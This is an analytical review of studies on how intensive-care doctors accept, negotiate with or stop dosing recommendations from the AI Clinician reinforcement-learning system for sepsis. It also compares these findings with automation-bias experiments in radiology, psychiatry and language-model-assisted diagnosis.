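Before the London experiment, doctors rated their agreement with four statements about AI, and the researchers combined the ratings into a single score. They then tested whether this score, or a doctor's years of experience, predicted the gap between the doctor's dose and the AI's. A negative correlation means that doctors with higher scores or more experience chose doses closer to the AI's.

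| | Fluid | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to AI | −0.078 (p = 0.075) | −0.074 (p = 0.092) |
| Years of experience | 0.001 (p = 0.862) | −0.086 (p = 0.047) |

Nagendran and colleagues reported no significant association in any of the four cases, although the last p-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold. That result would mean that more experienced doctors chose vasopressor doses slightly closer to the AI's. But experience would explain less than 1% of the variation in how far doctors' doses were from the AI's, and four independent tests have about a 19% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even if no association exists. The conclusion that these traits predicted little is reasonable, though its wording is slightly inaccurate.

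It is less clear that the traits don't affect how much the AI influences doctors. Like concordance, distance from the AI's dose doesn't distinguish doctors who were influenced by the AI from those who would have agreed with it anyway. The researchers also recruited a convenience sample, and doctors who strongly dislike AI may be less likely to volunteer to spend 45 minutes with it. A narrow range of attitudes in the sample would make any link harder to detect.

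Doctors were not keen to use the system. Afterwards, trainees rated their likelihood of using one like it at 2.55 out of 5 and senior doctors at 2.16, which was not a significant difference. Trainees were more interested than senior doctors in seeing peer and AI doses side by side (2.98 against 2.39). For deciding whether to use an AI system, the doctors rated the importance of randomised trials at 3.33 and of observational studies at 3.01. Their fluid doses shifted even though the published evidence for the AI Clinician was observational.

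Nagendran and colleagues suggest that acceptance may depend more on the patient than on the doctor. The decisions of one of the radiotherapy doctors fit this idea. The doctor kept every original dose for the lung cancer patients, noting that major trials had found no benefit from raising the dose and that "it's hard to have any confidence in these recommendations". But for a liver cancer patient, the same doctor cut a planned dose from 7 to 4 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) per session after seeing a recommendation of 4.2.

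## Why do doctors accept some parts of a recommendation and reject others?

The dose a doctor prescribes shows how far they moved toward the advice, but not why. The best evidence on the reasons comes from a 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues, in which 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while making decisions. Half of them treated a recommendation as several proposals (which treatment to give, how much and when) and accepted only the ones they agreed with. Some of their objections identified real defects in the AI Clinician, while others reflected a preference for their own habits.

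### Four patients and 72 advised decisions

The clinicians all worked in one large academic hospital system in the eastern United States. Each spent 20 to 50 minutes on a video call making treatment decisions for the same four patients, who were real patients from the MIMIC-IV records given invented names. The clinicians could see vital signs, laboratory results and past treatments, but could not examine the patients. They made the first decision unaided and the next three with advice from the retrained AI Clinician. The order of the patients was random, but the displays always came in the same order, each with more detail than the last. Clinicians found the system more useful when it came with an explanation, but they were no more likely to follow its advice.

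The researchers chose cases in which the policy departed from past doctors' usual treatment, for example by recommending a vasopressor and no fluid where doctors had mostly given fluid and no vasopressor. But the clinicians in the study chose only the direction of each change. For two of the four patients, most of the senior physicians agreed with the policy on direction.

| Patient | Policy's advice | What most senior physicians chose unaided |
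|---|---|---|
| Silva, 76: low blood pressure, on a ventilator | Same fluid, more vasopressor | More fluid, same vasopressor |
| Sturtevant, 39: diabetes and kidney disease, has had fluid | More of both | More fluid, same vasopressor |
| Williams, 74: heart failure, on a high vasopressor dose | More fluid, less vasopressor | The same as the policy |
| Thompson, 63: low blood pressure, has had both treatments | More fluid, same vasopressor | The same as the policy |

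Clinicians fully matched the system's recommendation in about 42% of decisions made with advice, compared with 33% without it. That 42% is about 30 of the 72 advised decisions, and only six of those went against the senior majority. Those six must have concerned Silva or Sturtevant, because the policy and the majority agreed about the other two patients. The remaining 24 or so concerned Williams or Thompson, and a clinician who ignored the system and treated them as usual would have matched it anyway.

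Assuming the random order spread the patients evenly across the displays, clinicians made the same choice as the policy about two-thirds of the time when it was also the usual choice, and about one-sixth of the time when it was not. These fractions are rough because there were so few decisions, and none of the differences between advised and unaided decisions was statistically significant.

### From first thought to final plan

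One clinician at first decided to follow advice to start a vasopressor. While rereading the chart, the clinician noticed that the woman had not had any fluid, and settled on the vasopressor and "a little fluid too". The patient was probably Silva. If so, the final plan differed from both the policy's recommendation, which left her fluid unchanged, and the choice of most senior clinicians, who left her vasopressor unchanged. A few decisions like this would explain how the advice could move clinicians away from the usual choice but not all the way to the recommended one.

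Sivaraman and colleagues call this behaviour negotiation. Clinicians also negotiated over quantity. One, who already thought a patient needed the fluid the system recommended, was happy to let it set the amount because that was "one less decision" to make. Others agreed with giving fluid but rejected the amount. The policy recommended more fluid for Sturtevant, and the senior physicians all favoured more too, but the policy's dose was only 75 mL over four hours. A clinician who planned to give her a litre would still have been counted as matching the policy on fluid, because the answer form recorded only the direction of change.

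Some clinicians accepted a treatment but not its timing. One did not object to a small dose of noradrenaline but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours. Another instead postponed a planned dose of fluid after seeing a recommendation for a vasopressor.

A clinician who wants to give fluid first and wait before starting a vasopressor may still be following the policy. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the original AI Clinician from its published code, which records only the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in each 4-hour step. A past doctor who gave fluid at noon and started noradrenaline at two o'clock could therefore be recorded as taking the same action as one who started both at noon. The display implied that both treatments should start together, but the model had never learned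 that timing.

Doctors behaved the same way with a different kind of model. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) gave 25 intensive-care fellows (doctors in specialist training) various kinds of information from a program that finds similar past patients. When the program suggested a second vasopressor for one patient, many agreed she might eventually need it but first wanted to see how she responded to fluid.

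A suggestion could also influence a decision just by raising an option. Of the 19 fellows who saw diuretics mentioned for another patient, 12 considered giving them and nine gave them. Of the six fellows who had no AI, only one considered them. Fellows seldom accepted advice that contradicted their first assessment, and only after working out a new explanation of the case themselves.

### Are there four kinds of doctor?

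Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the 24 clinicians into four groups based on the 2023 transcripts. Seven ignored the advice in every decision, although it sometimes reassured them or made them doubt themselves. Twelve negotiated, accepting some parts of a recommendation and rejecting others. Three judged each recommendation as a whole, adopting it when they were unsure and dismissing it when they were confident. Two always took at least part of the advice.

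| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions the advice did not affect | Decisions it partly changed | Decisions it brought fully into line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Trust (or rely) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 24 | 45 | 15 | 12 |

The first and last of the three decision counts come from the researchers' summary chart, and the middle one was found by subtraction. More clinicians were labelled negotiators than anything else, but partial acceptance was not the most common response to a recommendation. The advice had no effect on 45 of the 72 decisions, including half of the negotiators' decisions.

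According to the chart, the negotiators accepted only the fluid advice in six of their 36 decisions and only the vasopressor advice in three. They accepted the recommended quantity in four decisions, rejected it in two, and rejected the recommended timing in two. One decision could show several of these behaviours. The paper's text gives higher counts, such as 14 decisions that followed the advice on only one treatment, perhaps because it includes decisions that matched the advice but were not caused by it.

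The groups may not be stable types of doctor. The 24 clinicians made three decisions each, and the advice influenced 27 of the 72, or 37.5%. If every clinician had the same 37.5% chance of being influenced each time, about six would never be influenced and about one would be influenced every time. In the study, seven were never influenced and two were influenced every time. The paper also cites three of the same clinicians in its descriptions of both ignoring and negotiating.

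Negotiators rated the advice as more useful than other clinicians did, at 4.6 out of 7 versus 2.8. The gap could reflect a lasting difference in attitude, or the negotiators may just have happened to get advice they could use. Seniority did not obviously matter, since both clinicians who always accepted something were senior physicians, as were five of the seven who ignored everything.

The patient's condition seems to have mattered more. In 12 of their 36 decisions, negotiators considered how ill the patient was when deciding how far to rethink their own plan. They were more willing to accept unwelcome advice for a stable patient than for one who was getting worse. One clinician would have tried fluid but accepted a vasopressor instead, saying "it's a coin toss anyway". Sivaraman and colleagues still concluded that most clinicians brought a fairly fixed level of trust to every patient. Each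 clinician made only three decisions with advice, too few to establish whether their trust varied between patients.

### Tests the model cannot see

Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want to examine the patient before choosing. Options included an ultrasound scan and a passive leg raise, in which staff lift the patient's legs so that blood runs back toward the heart. If the heart then pumps more, the patient will probably benefit from fluid. One clinician said they would resolve a disagreement with the system about fluid by doing both tests at the bedside and deciding from the results.

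This objection is sound. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2026 guideline also suggests using tests such as the leg raise to guide fluid treatment, though the evidence is of low certainty. The AI Clinician's 48 variables don't include a leg-raise result, which affects both the policy and its advice for a particular patient.

Suppose 100 past patients had identical readings, and their doctors did a leg raise on each. Fifty responded and got fluid, and 45 of them survived. The other 50 got a vasopressor, and 35 of them survived. The records show 90% survival with fluid and 70% with a vasopressor, so a program would recommend fluid for everyone with those readings, including those it would harm. Offline RL avoids this error only if the data include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. A recent review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and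 Fluid Management in Sepsis*, calls this assumption "rarely true" and mentions clinicians' unrecorded overall impressions as a possible source of bias.

However, the objection supports doing the test without showing that the clinician's first plan was right. Tests also have limits. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues observed intensive-care teams, who told them that two doctors can interpret the same result differently. The teams often gave a small amount of fluid partly to see what happened, and one clinician explained that "response to treatment is diagnostic information". The AI Clinician has no way to value a treatment for what it would reveal to the doctor.

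### Fluids first

Eight clinicians in the 2023 study expected the system to follow the guideline, and several rejected advice to give a vasopressor before fluid. One said, "We never jump straight to vasopressors." But the guideline only suggests giving fluid first, and says that giving both at once may be warranted in unstable shock.

*Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and Howe, 2026) has since reported results for 1,000 emergency patients in the Australasian trial whose protocol had noted the lack of solid data. Half were assigned to early vasopressors and restricted fluid, and half to more fluid and later vasopressors. The first group received about 1.1 litres less fluid over the first day. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs was less common with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%).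 One investigator, quoted in MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*, said clinicians can safely use either approach.

Clinicians who refused vasopressor-first advice therefore rejected a reasonable option, but on average their patients probably missed little benefit. The trial compared broad strategies in patients who had just arrived at hospital and did not test AI advice. It cannot show what was best for Silva, who was already on a ventilator in intensive care.

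A new system may struggle to win clinicians' trust when it departs from a guideline. In Sivaraman and colleagues' *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians wanted AI to confirm decisions that guidelines already covered, but thought it would be more useful where guidelines gave little help. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians discussing an invented sepsis case were sceptical of AI for the first dose of fluid but more open to it for later fluid and the choice of vasopressor. Five people are very weak evidence, but their views are consistent with the first study.

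### Vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure

One clinician, looking at a patient whose blood pressure was not low, asked "why in the world is the AI asking me to start pressors?" and reported rapidly losing faith in the system.

The rebuilt AI Clinician that Ji and colleagues examined recommended an unusual treatment largely because of a small sample. In one of its 750 states, patients' readings were mostly normal. The most common treatment was 30 mL of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and 0.13 mcg/kg/min of vasopressor. Doctors had chosen that treatment only six times out of 632, and all six patients survived. Of the 161 patients who got the most common treatment, 148 (92%) survived. The policy recommended the rarer treatment because of its 100% survival rate, but if those six patients had also had a 92% chance of survival,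 all of them would still have survived about 60% of the time.

One woman in this state was recovering well from heart surgery, and her doctors were about to remove excess fluid. The policy would have restarted both treatments, which Ji and colleagues thought would probably have increased her risk of fluid on the lungs.

Ji and colleagues looked at the 100 patient states where doctors had most rarely chosen the treatment the policy recommended. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87 of the 100. These states accounted for about a quarter of the training data. The developers had dropped transitions seen fewer than five times, but some of the remaining recommendations were based on six or seven patients.

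When earlier critics raised the same concern, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that their first model could have learned some incorrect decisions. The 2023 study's policy came from newer records, so its errors may have differed, but it used the same method and a similar minimum count. A doctor who overrides such advice may well be rejecting a recommendation that arose from chance patterns in the data.

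### "Sprinkling water on her"

Clinicians also ridiculed some of the fluid doses. The system's third fluid level was 75 mL over four hours, or a little more than a tablespoon an hour. "I've never ordered such a small dose of fluids," said one clinician, who compared it to sprinkling water on the patient. Under the guideline, a 70 kg adult would receive about 700 mL an hour for the first three hours.

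The tiny doses come from a flaw in the model's design. Its fluid levels are quartiles of the recorded doses, and most 4-hour steps involved little fluid. Many of the recorded volumes were probably not meant to treat shock. Ji and colleagues note that 30 mL over four hours is about enough to keep a drip line open. Other developers have avoided the problem by choosing boundaries that make clinical sense. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) used levels whose lowest non-zero band covers doses up to 500 mL over four hours.

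A dose that looks absurd can still reflect a sensible strategy. A recommendation to give 75 mL, for example, effectively means giving almost no more fluid, which is a reasonable, restrictive approach. A clinician who dismisses the dose may never consider that option. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest recommending a general strategy, such as fluid without a vasopressor, unless there is evidence that the exact dose affects survival.

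### Four hours at a time

Four clinicians said they would not be comfortable committing to a risky treatment for four hours. They usually gave some fluid, came back within an hour or two, and decided again. They thought the four-hour interval suited fairly stable patients. Their objection is sound for unstable patients, and the guideline also calls for frequent reassessment.

The four-hour steps also distorted the model. In Ji and colleagues' training data, 4.9% of the patients who survived and left intensive care had a vasopressor recorded in their last step, perhaps in some cases because they had needed it only briefly at the start of those four hours. When the researchers simulated patients under the learned policy, 52.8% of survivors left intensive care while on a vasopressor, although doctors would normally wean a patient off the drug first. The developers also contributed to this error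 by treating patients who were still in intensive care when the recording window closed as discharged.

The four-hour interval is largely a convention inherited from the AI Clinician, and shorter steps are possible. Sun and Tang trained otherwise similar policies on steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Under one of the two training methods, the one-hour and two-hour policies were the most stable and had the best estimated results overall, but the advantage was modest. On records divided into two-hour steps, the two-hour policy scored 95.2 out of 100 and the four-hour policy 91.4, with widely overlapping margins of error. On four-hour records, their scores were practically equal. These scores are estimates from old records, so they don't show that patients would do better with hourly advice, but they give little reason to keep four-hour steps when clinicians want shorter ones.

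### No trial evidence, and "what I would personally do"

Several clinicians said that they would read the evidence and decide whether to trust the system before using it. One would take it more seriously after a favourable study in a leading medical journal. This was reasonable, since nobody had tested the AI Clinician prospectively. But a lack of trials is a reason to discount all of the system's advice equally, so it does not explain why a clinician would accept the fluid recommendation and reject the vasopressor one. The clinicians also agreed that good evidence would not override their judgement about an individual patient, so they might still accept only part of a recommendation after a successful trial.

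They disagreed about what evidence to collect. Two wanted a randomised trial, and two others proposed checking whether patients did better when doctors accepted the advice. That comparison could easily mislead, because if doctors accept advice more readily for stable patients, as the negotiators did, those patients will tend to do better whether or not the advice is good.

Five clinicians, mostly experienced ones, objected when the system did not recommend what they would have done, which is the objection that looks most like plain resistance. One said that a recommendation stopped being useful when it departed from "what I would personally do with the patient". Some assumed that the system reflected the habits of average doctors, whom they considered less skilled than themselves. This was partly a misunderstanding, because the policy selects the treatments with the best estimated outcomes,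 however unusual they are. Clinicians' personal standards also differed. Two thought that the system sometimes recommended too much fluid, while others complained that it recommended far too little.

One senior physician imagined being won over by a system that agreed with their decisions 95% of the time, so that it could run overnight without waking anyone. Such a system could save a lot of work, but it could improve on the physician's decisions only in the 5% of cases where it disagreed, and by this standard those disagreements would count as mistakes.

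## Do doctors stop unsafe recommendations?

Festor and colleagues used a mock ward at Imperial College London to test how often intensive-care doctors stop unsafe recommendations. The doctors said they would stop 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. When a doctor makes the final decision, some of the safety comes from that doctor noticing dangerous advice and refusing it. A system that ran overnight without waking anyone, as one senior physician imagined, would need to be safe without that check.

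### Six patients in a mock ward

Each of the 38 doctors made a simulated ward round of six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor read a handover note and a paper chart, checked a monitor and examined a mannequin. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave only standard answers to questions. The doctor then prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, rated their confidence, and could ask for a senior colleague's help (or a second opinion, if already senior).

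Next, a screen showed the system's recommendation, and the doctor answered the questions again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended dose if the system were about to give it automatically.

Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, for a total of 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice. The first recommendation was always safe so that doctors would begin with some trust in the system. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives the safe and unsafe doses for each patient, with fluid in ml/h and noradrenaline in mcg/kg/min.

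| Patient | Safe: fluid | Safe: noradrenaline | Unsafe: fluid | Unsafe: noradrenaline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 50: pneumonia, early in treatment | 900 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Woman, 84: urinary infection, has had fluid | 70 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Woman, 42: COVID-19, new infection after eight days on a ventilator | 50 | 0.04 | 100 | 0.54 |
| Man, 63: perforated bowel, on 0.34 of noradrenaline | 236 | 0.38 | 20 | 0 |
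| Woman, 33: infected heart valves, on 0.04 | 30 | 0.02 | 278 | 0.47 |
| Man, 29: infection destroying soft tissue, on 0.14 and rising | 0 | 0.19 | 377 | 0.02 |

The 33-year-old woman had severe leaks in two heart valves and probably fluid on her lungs. The unsafe advice would have raised her noradrenaline nearly twelvefold, making her heart pump against more resistance and forcing more blood backwards through the damaged valves towards her lungs. The extra fluid would have made the congestion worse.

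The 2025 article describes her blood pressure as elevated, but in the case notes it was 103/38, a mean of about 60 mmHg. That is slightly below the usual target of 65, so a doctor who looked only at the mean might have seen some reason for a higher dose.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), the research team's three doctors designed the cases. In a pilot, doctors from Imperial's critical-care research group agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. The labels therefore reflect what most specialists would consider dangerous.

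### Stopping the dose and asking for help

Doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations and about 44 of the 152 safe ones. The 95% confidence intervals for the stopping rates are 75% to 91% for unsafe recommendations and 21% to 37% for safe ones, so doctors could clearly tell the two kinds apart.

The paper's abstract reports a higher figure, with 92% of clinicians rejecting unsafe recommendations, compared with 29% for safe ones. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 92% includes about seven trials in which the doctor would have let the unsafe dose go ahead but asked for a second opinion, while the 29% includes only trials in which the doctor stopped the dose. Doctors also asked for a second opinion after 36% of safe recommendations. If those requests were included, the figure for safe recommendations would be between 36% and 65%.

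Festor and colleagues reason that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the unsafe dose. That is plausible, but the requests for help are weak evidence that doctors had noticed the danger. Doctors wanted help in 40% of trials before seeing any advice and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice, so some requests were probably a reaction to it. But doctors who would have let the unsafe dose through asked for help in about seven of 13 trials (54%), no more often than doctors in general. The senior colleague would also have to spot the problem, and the senior doctors in this experiment would have let through about one unsafe recommendation in six.

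| Response to unsafe advice | Junior doctors | Senior doctors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped it | 79% | 83% | 83% |
| Stopped it or asked for a second opinion | 94% | 91% | 92% |

The junior and senior stopping rates do not average to the overall figure. Juniors, who had less than five years' experience in intensive care, made up 17 of the 38 doctors, so the average should be about 81%. The discrepancy is roughly one trial and changes nothing important.

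Festor and colleagues describe a non-significant trend for juniors to stop advice less often than seniors, but a gap of four percentage points in groups this small could easily be chance. The two groups differed much more clearly in how often they asked for a second opinion, which juniors did 70% of the time and seniors 28%. Doctors neither stopped nor sought help with six unsafe recommendations, and the percentages imply that seniors made four of those six decisions. Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors might use some tools only if they can consult a senior, but these results give little reason to exempt seniors from a similar check.

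Doctors would also have stopped more than a quarter of the safe recommendations, far more than expected from the 7% disagreement in the pilot. This is probably partly because doctors prescribe differently. Among the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data, fluid prescriptions before any advice differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 ml/h. A doctor who planned to give the 50-year-old man 300 ml/h could reasonably object to a machine giving him 900, even if most specialists would accept that dose. Stopping a recommendation also had no consequences in the experiment, because no patient went untreated and no one had to justify the decision.

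### Changed doses and a persuasive nurse

Doctors can refuse an unsafe dose and still let it influence what they prescribe. They changed at least one dose in 46% of all trials. On average, they shifted noradrenaline doses by 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. They shifted fluid doses less after unsafe advice (40 ml/h) than after safe advice (80 ml/h).

An average noradrenaline shift of 0.08 is twice the dose the woman with infected heart valves was receiving. This shift does not necessarily mean that doctors trusted unsafe advice more, because the unsafe noradrenaline doses were usually far from what they had planned. Among the doctors with eye-tracking data, final noradrenaline doses after unsafe advice were still 0.30 mcg/kg/min from the recommendation on average, so most did not come close to adopting it.

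The unsafe recommendation of 0.75 for the 84-year-old woman markedly influenced doctors' noradrenaline doses. This influence was not apparent among doctors who had not asked for help, so the doctors most influenced by the advice tended to be those who wanted a colleague to check their decision. A request for help may therefore be more useful as protection against a distorted dose than as a sign that the doctor has recognised dangerous advice.

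In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse then argued up to three times against the doctor's decision. If the doctor chose to stop the dose, the nurse asked, "But hasn't this AI seen thousands more patients than we have?" The other arguments were that new technology is pointless if nobody uses it, and that the family might object if the doctor went against the AI and something went wrong. If the doctor chose to allow the dose, the nurse gave similar arguments for stopping it.

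Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both juniors, would have stopped the unsafe dose but agreed to let it through. No one switched from accepting the dose to stopping it, although at the overall stopping rate about six or seven doctors would have initially accepted it. With only 38 trials, the true rate at which such a nurse changes doctors' minds could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. A consultant, or a nurse the doctor had worked with for years, might also have more influence than a researcher following a script. Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the technology's benefits, limits and legal position could have prevented the two reversals, but they did not test one.

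### If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe

No hospital would knowingly use a system that gave unsafe advice a third of the time. If doctors stopped recommendations at the same rates with a much safer system, most of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. Doctors who stop 83% of these would catch about eight and let about two through. They would also stop 29% of the 990 safe recommendations, or about 287. Only about 3% of the 295 recommendations they stopped would be unsafe.

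| Unsafe recommendations per 1,000 | Unsafe ones let through | Safe ones stopped | Share of stops that concern unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 (as in the experiment) | 57 | 193 | 59% |
| 100 | 17 | 261 | 24% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 287 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 290 | 0.3% |

A unit with 20 patients, each getting a new recommendation every four hours, would receive 120 recommendations a day. If 1% were unsafe, doctors would stop about 34 safe recommendations every day and let one unsafe recommendation through about every five days.

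Nobody knows what share of a trained policy's advice would be unsafe on a ward, but it could be above 1%. About a quarter of the rebuilt AI Clinician's training data came from states where doctors had rarely chosen the treatment it recommends. If a tenth of the advice in those states were unsafe, that alone would make about 2.5% of all recommendations unsafe.

Stopping a safe recommendation is less wasteful than answering a false alarm, because the doctor may lose only a few seconds and then prescribe another reasonable dose. But if the policy's doses are better on average, each unnecessary stop gives up some of that benefit. A doctor who disagrees with the system 30 times a day may also start dismissing its recommendations without reading them. Some clinicians in the 2023 think-aloud study ignored every recommendation, which would protect patients from the system's unsafe doses but make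 the system useless.

Doctors might instead stop fewer safe and unsafe recommendations alike because nothing bad seems to happen when they let one through. If both stopping rates fell by half, then out of 1,000 recommendations, doctors would stop about 144 safe ones and let six unsafe ones through, instead of two. About 3% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe, as before. For half of the stopped recommendations to be unsafe, doctors would have to keep stopping 83% of the unsafe ones while stopping fewer than 1% of the safe ones.

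Experience is unlikely to teach doctors to stop unsafe recommendations, because a doctor who stops a dose never learns what it would have done. Each doctor in the simulation saw two unsafe recommendations in under an hour, so the experiment did not test how well doctors would recognise the first one after weeks of acceptable advice.

### Does this show automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it. It can lead to omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice. The simulation tested only commission errors. Accepting a wrong recommendation is not enough to establish automation bias, because the doctor might have made the same mistake alone.

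Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a stricter test. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates. They counted automation bias only when wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement. The rate was about 7%, although the AI improved the experts' accuracy overall.

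The sepsis simulation cannot provide the same measure, because the correct doses are unknown and doctors were asked whether to stop the system only after seeing its advice. A doctor might plan to give the 50-year-old man 60 ml/h of fluid and then let the system give 40. Most specialists would consider that dangerous, but the doctor would have chosen a similar dose before seeing the advice. The doctors who missed the most unsafe recommendations had initially chosen doses further from the group's average, although the association was not statistically significant. In the clearest cases of a correct decision being reversed, it was the nurse who persuaded the two junior doctors to change their minds.

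Wrong advice may also mislead people whether or not it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. To isolate a bias towards machines, Festor and colleagues would have needed to attribute some of the same unsafe doses to a human colleague.

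The simulation therefore shows that doctors accept some unsafe advice and change doses after seeing it, but not how much of this is due to automation bias. Several features of the experiment made unsafe advice easier to reject, so the high stopping rate does not mean that such bias would be rare on a ward.

The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme. In three cases, the unsafe noradrenaline dose was at least eight times the safe one. A simple software limit, such as a rule against changing noradrenaline by more than 0.1 mcg/kg/min in an hour, would have blocked five of the six unsafe recommendations and none of the safe ones before a doctor saw them. Choosing that limit after seeing the doses makes it look more effective than it is, and a real patient who is rapidly getting worse may need a larger change. With sensible limits in place, doctors would mostly face less obvious errors, such as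 an ordinary volume of fluid for a patient who already has too much. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that borderline advice might produce different results.

Doctors also had reason to be wary because they had heard that no one had tested the system prospectively. A doctor using an approved product every day would probably be less wary. A third of the advice was unsafe, so even a doctor who somewhat trusted the system at first might have stopped trusting it by the fourth or fifth patient.

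The doctors were not under time pressure and had no second deteriorating patient to attend to. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make experts more likely to abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice, but it did increase their reliance on the AI and the size of their errors when they were misled. Other research is mixed, and Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation less when time was short. If the pathology result carried over to sepsis, busy doctors might accept unsafe doses about as often as unhurried ones, but move their own prescriptions further towards those doses.

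Finally, doctors had to commit to a dose before they saw the advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. On a ward, a recommendation might already be on the screen when the doctor opens the chart.

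Eye-tracking showed that doctors did not look at the chart, monitor or mannequin more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They had examined the patient minutes earlier and most rejected the unsafe advice, so this does not necessarily mean that they failed to search for contrary evidence.

### Wrong advice in other fields of medicine

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some reason to expect that specialists doing familiar work will resist bad advice. It reviews experiments with AI systems that explain their output. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Three of the nine gave experts a realistic task, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also gave experts a realistic task. But several medical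 experiments have found large automation bias effects among professionals.

The experiment most similar to sepsis treatment was on antidepressants. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, fictional patients with depression. As in the sepsis simulation, researchers wrote the advice and made a third of it wrong. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient, scoring the best choices 1, fair ones 0.5 and the worst 0.

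Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice and significantly lower, 0.299, with wrong advice. With right advice they scored 0.384, which was not significantly better than their score without advice. The average across all advised cases was 0.356, so the harm from wrong advice cancelled the small apparent gain from right advice.

A doctor could overlook these wrong recommendations more easily than a twelvefold increase in noradrenaline. One was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines recommend other drugs over it. The clinicians also chose a drug from a list, whereas the sepsis doctors could reject a recommended dose and still move partway towards it.

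*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was much larger. Twenty-seven radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

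Experience protected readers more fully in a smaller study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. With AI, half of the scans had a false mark suggesting an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. The three inexperienced readers were certain that no aneurysm was present at those places in 63% of readings without the marks, but in only 23% with them. The three very experienced readers were certain in 63% of readings both times. But the AI also helped the inexperienced readers find all of the real aneurysms, up from 69% without it.

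Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. The nurse in the sepsis simulation made much the same argument. That argument could influence doctors more on a real ward than in the simulation, where they knew that no patient or family could sue them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026) reports a randomised trial of advice from a language model. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered answers. For the other half, researchers had inserted errors into three of the six answers. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a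 difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

Only half of the second group's cases had errors, so the loss on the cases with errors was probably closer to 28 points. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Training did not prevent the harm, but without an untrained group, the trial could not show whether training reduced it.

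The mammography and language-model trial figures both compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of each gap comes from losing correct help, not from being misled. Both tasks also have answers that experts can establish, so agreeing with a wrong diagnosis is an error, whereas a doctor treating sepsis can move slightly towards a bad dose and still prescribe an acceptable one. Language models also advise in fluent prose, which may persuade people in ways that two bare numbers do not.

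For these reasons, none of the percentages applies to sepsis. But the experiments show that professionals can fail to reject wrong advice far more often than the sepsis doctors did, especially when the advice is plausible and they have reason to trust its source.

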